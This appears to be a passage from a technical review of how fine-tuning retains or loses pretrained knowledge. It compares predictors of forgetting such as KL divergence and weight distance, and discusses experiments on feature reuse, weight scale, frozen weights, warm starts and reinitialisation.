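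### Predicting forgetting from weights or outputs

Weight distance could still be useful if it predicted forgetting on average. Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with other predictors in an experiment small enough to repeat many times. They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on digits and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

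The digit task was to tell odd from even. The network had ten outputs, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit. This let the researchers train networks that were equally good at the task but gave different answers. One method labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label. They used five methods, with about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints for each.

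Their main predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's output probabilities before and after fine-tuning, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the pretrained network and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. Suppose the pretrained network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20% for some even digit. If fine-tuning doesn't change these probabilities, the divergence is 0. If the fine-tuned network instead gives 96% to the label 0 and 1% to each of the other four even labels, the divergence is 2.08, although both networks are always right that the digit is even.

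The researchers fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting for each predictor. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve accounts for.

| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, pretrained to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to pretrained | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
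| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Euclidean distance between activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes in activations | 0.52 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Weight change predicts forgetting to some extent, but much less well than KL divergence does. Weighting the changes by their importance to the old task (using the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to each weight) still left 42% of the variation in forgetting unexplained. Euclidean distance between the probabilities, another way to compare outputs, was no more useful than the best weight measures.

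In a further test, the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the network's outputs least, then trained on those labels. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that the divergence isn't just a by-product of the training method. They also found that individual training steps with a larger divergence tended to point more towards higher loss on clothing, so the direction of the update mattered here too.

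The fit was weaker for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. KL divergence predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71. The table of other predictors covers only the small network, so we don't know how well weight change would have predicted forgetting in the language model.

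Other studies have found weaker relationships between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reported a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, or an $R^2$ of about 0.27. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another. These correlations are very uncertain because each comparison included only six fine-tuned models. Still, KL divergence on the new task seems to be a useful predictor of forgetting in some settings, but not in all.

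There is a good theoretical reason to measure the divergence on inputs from the old task instead. If the network's old probabilities $p_A$ match the true frequencies of the answers, and $p_B$ are its probabilities after further training, the rise in its average loss is

$$-\sum_y p_A\ln p_B + \sum_y p_A\ln p_A = \mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p_B)$$

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that forgetting and KL divergence on a task are the same thing if the network has fully learned that task. *CRAFT* (2026) proves a related result for networks that haven't fully learned the old task: the divergence on old prompts limits how far an average score can fall. Divergence on new inputs gives no such guarantee, because a network can keep its answers there nearly constant and change them elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues chose new inputs because a language model has too many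 old tasks to test them all.

### What similar weights do support

Cosine similarity between weights can still help tell whether networks came from the same original model, even if one has been damaged. Altaf's randomly altered models, for example, would pass any such test.

Similar weights also make it more likely that two networks share a region of low loss. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network often have no barrier between them, but Ainsworth and colleagues cite earlier work in which some pairs had one. A direct test for a barrier is better, and it should measure loss on the task in question. Two networks fine-tuned on clothing could have low loss on clothing everywhere along the line between their weights and still fail on digits at every point.

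Showing that fine-tuning preserved an ability requires testing it before and after, with questions in a format each model can handle. Comparing output probabilities on old inputs can reveal changes that accuracy misses, such as an answer that is still correct but much less certain. If the ability seems lost, experimenters can look for remnants of it by retraining the model and checking whether it learns the ability faster than a network that never had it.

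To claim that the ability survived because the weights moved so little, the experimenter also needs to test random updates that match the size of the real update in each matrix. If the network still works after these, the small size of the change may be enough to explain why the ability survived. If the network fails, as Qwen3-0.6B did, the ability must have survived because of the direction of the real update.

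## What retention says about the use of prior knowledge

Networks usually learn a new task faster from pretrained weights than from random ones, and they often end up more accurate. Even if a fine-tuned network has kept most of its starting weights, it may not be using what it learned in pretraining, because pretrained weights can help in other ways. The table gives three explanations for the benefit, which may all be partly true.

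| Explanation | Why pretraining helps | If the network keeps its starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feature reuse | The layers already detect patterns that the new task needs | The kept weights still do useful work |
| Scale and simple statistics | The weights have a suitable size and fit general properties of the data | Other weights with the same statistics would have done as well |
| An easy region | Gradient descent quickly finds a good solution nearby | A solution was close to the start, but its features may be different |

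The absence of loss barriers between fine-tuned networks is consistent with the idea that pre-training puts the weights in a region where optimization is easy. It is also consistent with feature reuse, since networks that keep the same features tend to stay close together. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to remove the features and measure how much of the benefit of pre-training remains.

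### Shuffled images

Neyshabur and colleagues made the pretrained features less useful by cutting the images of the new task into square blocks and shuffling the blocks at random. The images were 224 pixels wide, so blocks of 224 pixels left them intact and blocks of one pixel destroyed every shape. In the most extreme version, the red, green and blue values of each pixel also moved independently. For each block size, they compared a fine-tuned network (P-T) with one trained from random weights (RI-T), using the relative difference in test accuracy $A$:

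$$100 \cdot \frac{A_{\text{P-T}} - A_{\text{RI-T}}}{A_{\text{P-T}}}$$

This benefit shrank on photographs and clipart as the blocks got smaller, which is what one would expect from feature reuse. It didn't shrink on quick drawings, although these look least like the photographs used in pretraining. However, the relative benefit can stay the same while the absolute benefit shrinks. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20% for the fine-tuned network and from 60% to 15% for the other, the relative benefit is 25% both times, but the gap narrows from 20 points to 5.

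Shuffling had a different effect on training speed, measured as the average accuracy on the training images over 100 passes. The fine-tuned networks stayed fairly fast at every block size, while the networks with random starting weights became much slower. The advantage remained even when every pixel was out of place, so recognisable shapes can't explain it in that case.

Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the faster training on shuffled images to low-level statistics, such as the overall mix of pixel values, which shuffling doesn't change. But the pretrained network also had well-scaled weights, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the statistics. Faster training may also be of limited value here, because a network can fit scrambled training images partly by memorising them.

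### Filters and weight scale in medical images

A more direct test copies the scale of the pretrained weights without their features, as Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues did in *Transfusion* (2019). They trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in about 250,000 photographs of the retina, and five chest diseases in 223,000 X-rays. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network rates a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50%.

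On the retina photographs, pretraining on ImageNet raised ResNet-50's score only from 96.4% to 96.7%. Smaller networks, with 1 to 9 million weights, gained at most 0.1 points. With only 5,000 training images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score more, from 92.2% to 94.6%.

Raghu and colleagues also displayed the first layer's filters as pictures, before and after training. Networks trained on ImageNet typically develop Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. ResNet-50's filters hardly changed when it was trained on retinal images, whether it started from pretrained or random weights. The persistence of the pretrained filters therefore does not by itself show that the network was reusing them.

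The filters of a smaller network, with 2.1 million weights, changed much more than those of ResNet-50. The smaller network developed no Gabor filters when it trained from scratch, and fine-tuning erased some of the ones it had learned in pretraining. Raghu and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 has far more weights than the task needs, so its lowest layers can stay close to their initial weights, whatever those are.

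To copy only the scale of the pretrained weights, they calculated the mean and variance in each layer and drew new random weights with the same mean and variance. This removes all the features. The table gives ResNet-50's scores on retinal images.

| Starting weights | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| Random weights with pretrained mean and variance | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
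| Pretrained weights | 94.8% | 95.7% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, copying only the scale of the pretrained weights gave 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added. With more images, the differences are too small to divide up reliably. Copying the scale also made training faster on retinal images and on four of the five chest diseases. Part of the reason may be batch normalisation, which makes the speed of learning depend on the scale of the weights.

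The pretrained features mattered too. When Raghu and colleagues froze the lower layers and trained only those above, pretrained layers worked much better than random ones on retinal images, although the gap was smaller on X-rays. They also copied the pretrained weights of some layers and started the others at random. Copying the first layer alone gave the largest single gain in training speed.

Gabor filters generated from a formula were as good for this purpose as the pretrained first layer, so the network evidently benefited from having edge detectors, whether or not they came from ImageNet. But edge detectors can't explain most of the gain in accuracy. With 5,000 images, copying the first layer raised the score by 0.7 points, and copying every layer raised it by 2.4.

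### Pretraining on random labels

Pretraining can help even when it teaches the network nothing about any real task. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. When fine-tuned on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images, it learned faster than a network with random starting weights, whether the new labels were real or random.

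Pretraining still sped up fine-tuning when Maennel and colleagues first scaled the weights back to their original norm, so the speedup was not due only to the larger weights that training tends to produce. Final test accuracy on real labels, however, was lower than without pretraining.

They trace part of the effect to the statistics of the images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so small patches of an image differ mostly in overall brightness and much less in fine detail. The principal components of the patches are the directions in which they vary, and mathematically they are the eigenvectors $v_i$ of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$. Maennel and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed inputs and random labels, the covariance matrix $\Sigma_w$ of the trained first-layer weights has the same eigenvectors:

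$$\Sigma_x v_i = \sigma_i^2 v_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Sigma_w v_i = \tau_i^2 v_i$$

The amount of variation along each direction can differ, so $\tau_i$ need not equal $\sigma_i$. The proof relies on symmetry. Random labels and random starting weights don't favour any direction, so only the images can. The alignment also appeared in experiments with real images, with both random and real labels. It was hard to see in single filters but became visible across the filters of 70 networks.

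Useful structure in the starting weights can therefore come from the inputs alone. An experimenter could measure how much a network gains from knowledge of its old task by comparing it with a matched network pretrained on the same images with shuffled labels.

Pretraining on random labels can also slow later learning, as it did when the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes were different. The later layers had specialised in the memorised labels, which left more of their ReLU units inactive.

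### Reusing old features and learning new ones

A network can reuse features and still learn new ones. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study a task that depends on $m+1$ features, $m$ of which the network learned in pretraining. The network has one hidden unit for each feature. The first $m$ units start with the correct weights, and the last starts with very small random weights.

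In their method, the output layer learns much faster than the hidden layer. The length of each hidden unit's weight vector $w_i$ then stays constant, so only its direction can change, at a speed that depends on its length:

$$\text{speed of turning} \propto \frac{1}{\|w_i\|^2}$$

For the same gradient, a unit of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as a unit of length 1. The small, unused unit can therefore learn the new feature before the others have moved noticeably. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, in the limit of a vanishingly small unit, the number of examples needed grows only with the number of inputs and doesn't depend on $m$. A network with random starting weights needs more examples. In this setting, pretraining therefore lets the network learn a feature it would otherwise have missed, rather than only speeding up learning. The proof assumes perfect pretraining, normally distributed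 inputs and features at right angles to each other.

Distances between weights can mislead here too. A unit of length 0.01 can move by at most 0.02, even if it reverses direction, so the hidden layer looks almost unchanged although it has learned a new feature. The unit's output weight has to grow to about 100 to make up for its small size.

Often a network could solve the new task with either old or new features. In the simple network that Anguita and colleagues analysed, training finds the solution with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for giving an input a weight of $\beta$ in the new task is

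$$q(\beta)=\frac{s}{4}\left(1-\sqrt{1+\frac{4\beta^2}{s^2}}+\frac{2\beta}{s}\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac{2\beta}{s}\right)$$

$$s = 2c\,(1+b)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta_{\text{PT}}/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2$$

Here $\beta_{\text{PT}}$ is the input's weight after pretraining, $c$ is the overall scale of the original random weights, $b$ compares the scales of the two layers, and $\gamma$ is the size of the new output layer's starting weights.

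Suppose that $c = 0.1$, $b = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$. The penalty for giving a weight of 1 to an input that pretraining ignored is 0.75, while the penalty for an input that already had a weight of 1 is 0.21. The first penalty is 3.5 times the second, so the network will tend to use the input that already had a weight if both fit the data. With $\gamma = 3$, the penalties are 0.053 and 0.044, and the ratio is only 1.2. The same pretrained knowledge can therefore have a strong or a weak influence, depending on how the experimenter sets the new output layer.

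Inherited weights can also make a network worse. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, analyse a network that inherits a fraction $\alpha$ of another network's filters and starts the rest at random. Each image contains noise and a signal that reveals its class. One part of the signal, $u$, is the same in both tasks. Inheritance helps, or at least does no harm, when the following quantity is large:

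$$\Gamma = \frac{\alpha^2 N_1 \|u\|^4}{\sigma_1^2\,\sigma_2^2\,d}$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of examples in the old task, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the noise levels in the two tasks, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Doubling the strength of the shared signal raises $\Gamma$ as much as collecting 16 times as many old examples.

If the shared signal is very weak, a large old dataset can reduce accuracy. It gives the inherited filters large weights, which add little to the shared signal but amplify the noise in the new images. In simulations with no shared signal, inheritance reduced accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' main experiments with real photographs showed only benefits. A ResNet-34 trained on 20 classes of CIFAR-100 improved from 68.4% to 71.0% when it inherited weights from a network trained on 40 other classes, and to 80.4% with 80. Classes from one dataset probably have a lot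 in common, so these experiments weren't a strong test of what happens when the shared signal is weak.

### Frozen weights after blurred images

A network can also keep weights because it has lost the ability to change them. Zilly, Achille and colleagues describe how this happens in *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning* (2021). Suppose three weights affect the output only through their product $abc$. The gradient for $a$ is then proportional to $bc$, so if all three are zero, none of them receives a gradient. In an image classifier, the three can be a weight in a filter, the batch normalisation weight that rescales the filter's output, and a weight in the next layer that is applied to the result.

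Weight decay can push such weights to zero and hold them there. If all three have size $\theta$, the gradient pulls on each with strength $g\theta^2$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to their product. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ pulls each towards zero with strength $\lambda\theta$, which is stronger than the gradient's pull whenever $\theta < \lambda/g$. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $g = 1$, weights smaller than 0.001 shrink to zero. Two weights that multiply only each other can move away from zero more easily, because the gradient's pull is then $g\theta$, which is stronger than weight decay if $g$ is greater than $\lambda$, however small the weights are.

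Zilly and colleagues tested this by training networks on blurred CIFAR-10 images and then on sharp ones. Between the two stages, they "reset" some of the networks by adding to every filter a small multiple of a filter that passes its input on unchanged. They also increased the batch normalisation weights. The table shows accuracy on sharp images, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Ordinary retraining | Retraining after the reset |
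|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| All-CNN (no skip connections) | 83.1% | 88.7% |
| AlexNet (no batch normalisation weights) | 87.5% | 87.3% |

AlexNet had no frozen weights and gained nothing from the reset, which supports the explanation. But a ResNet-18 without trainable batch normalisation weights had no frozen weights either, and its accuracy still rose from 85.1% to 87.4%. Its results varied widely between runs, so the gain could be due to chance. The reset also changes every filter and may help in other ways.

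A separate test shows more clearly that zeros are harmful only in certain combinations. Zilly and colleagues set weights in untrained networks to zero until about 98% of all weights were zero or close to it. Networks in which the zeros formed frozen triplets reached 14.0% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while those without frozen pairs or triplets reached 92.1%.

A frozen weight is fully retained by any measure of weight distance, but it contributes nothing to the output. Frozen weights can still help by making a network insensitive to irrelevant differences between images, and the best networks after retraining had a small number of them.

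In ten other transfers between datasets, the reset raised accuracy by 0 to 1.5 percentage points. It helped only when there was enough new data. The reset hurt a network pretrained on ImageNet when the network was fine-tuned on a small part of Fashion-MNIST's training images, but helped when it was fine-tuned on all of them. Zilly and colleagues suggest that the constraints inherited from pretraining are useful when there is little new data. The size of the gain on the full set is uncertain, because in the main comparison the reset network also trained with a higher learning rate, 0.05 instead of 0.003.

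### The cost of warm starts

Inherited weights can reduce accuracy even when the old and new data are of the same kind. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), Ash and Adams trained an 18-layer ResNet on half of their CIFAR-10 training images and then on all of them. They compared this "warm start" with training on all the images from random weights. With SGD, the warm-started network reached 51.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 56.2% from random weights. With Adam, the scores were 74.4% and 78.0%. Both kinds of network fitted the training images equally well, so the pretrained weights led to a region where training loss was low but accuracy on new images was worse.

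The training settings may explain part of this. Ash and Adams ran SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the same slow setting at which Das and colleagues found that the scale of random starting weights had a lasting effect on accuracy. When Ash and Adams tried other learning rates and batch sizes, some warm-started networks performed as well as those trained from random weights, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. Good performance went with losing the starting weights in this experiment, but the loss may not have caused the improvement, since a higher learning rate could both erase the starting weights and improve accuracy in some other way.

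Ash and Adams found a way to keep the benefit of earlier training, which they call "shrink and perturb". Before each new stage, it multiplies every weight by a factor $\kappa$ below 1 and adds a little random noise $p$:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \kappa\,\theta_{\text{old}} + p$$

In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases or batch normalisation, multiplying every weight by $\kappa$ multiplies every output by $\kappa^L$. With $\kappa = 0.6$ and three layers, the outputs shrink to 22% of their original size. Their ranking doesn't change, so the network gives the same answers with less confidence. The lower confidence raises the loss on old images, which brings their gradients closer in size to those from new images. Without the shrinking, the gradients from new images dominate training.

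When Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time, networks with $\kappa = 0.6$ were as accurate as networks retrained from random weights each time and trained much faster. Evidently the relative values of the old weights were useful, but their full size was a hindrance. These experiments used no data augmentation or learning-rate schedule, so the gap might be smaller with a modern training recipe.

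They also pretrained networks on one dataset and fine-tuned them on varying amounts of another. Starting from the pretrained weights often worked better when there was little new data, but starting from random weights frequently worked better as the amount grew. For some dissimilar datasets, random weights were better at every size. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the two.

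### Reinitialising selected weights

Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026), in *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, propose replacing only some of the pretrained weights before fine-tuning. They replace the 5%, 10% or 25% of weights closest to zero, which they consider to have become inactive. They tried four kinds of replacement at each percentage, for twelve variants in all. The most successful variants set these weights to the mean of the pretrained weights, with or without a little noise, while larger random values reduced accuracy.

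They tested the method on three networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the best variant for each network and dataset.

| Dataset | SimpleNet | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 57.9% → 60.4% | 71.7% → 72.0% | 71.6% → 71.8% |
| Brain scans | 96.1% → 95.3% | 95.1% → 95.6% | 97.7% → 98.0% |
| Fruit | 82.3% → 82.7% | 88.8% → 89.7% | 89.9% → 90.7% |

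Accuracy rose in eight of the nine cases, but Coetzer and colleagues found the gain statistically significant in only four. Even those four are less certain than they look, because the tests didn't correct for choosing the best of twelve variants, which will often beat the baseline by luck. One of them is the transformer's 0.2-point gain on textures, which is surprising because its runs typically varied by about 0.9 points. The clearest gain in speed was on textures, where ResNet-50 trained in 129 passes through the data instead of 218.

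It is also unclear whether the method works by reviving inactive weights. A weight's gradient depends on the activations and other weights around it, so a weight near zero can still learn. Zilly and colleagues' networks trained well with 98% of their weights near zero, as long as the zeros didn't form frozen pairs or triplets. In Boursier and Flammarion's theory, the units with the smallest weights learn fastest. The mean of a layer's weights is also usually close to zero, so the most successful replacements probably changed the selected weights very little. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen weights would help show whether the method's choice of weights matters.
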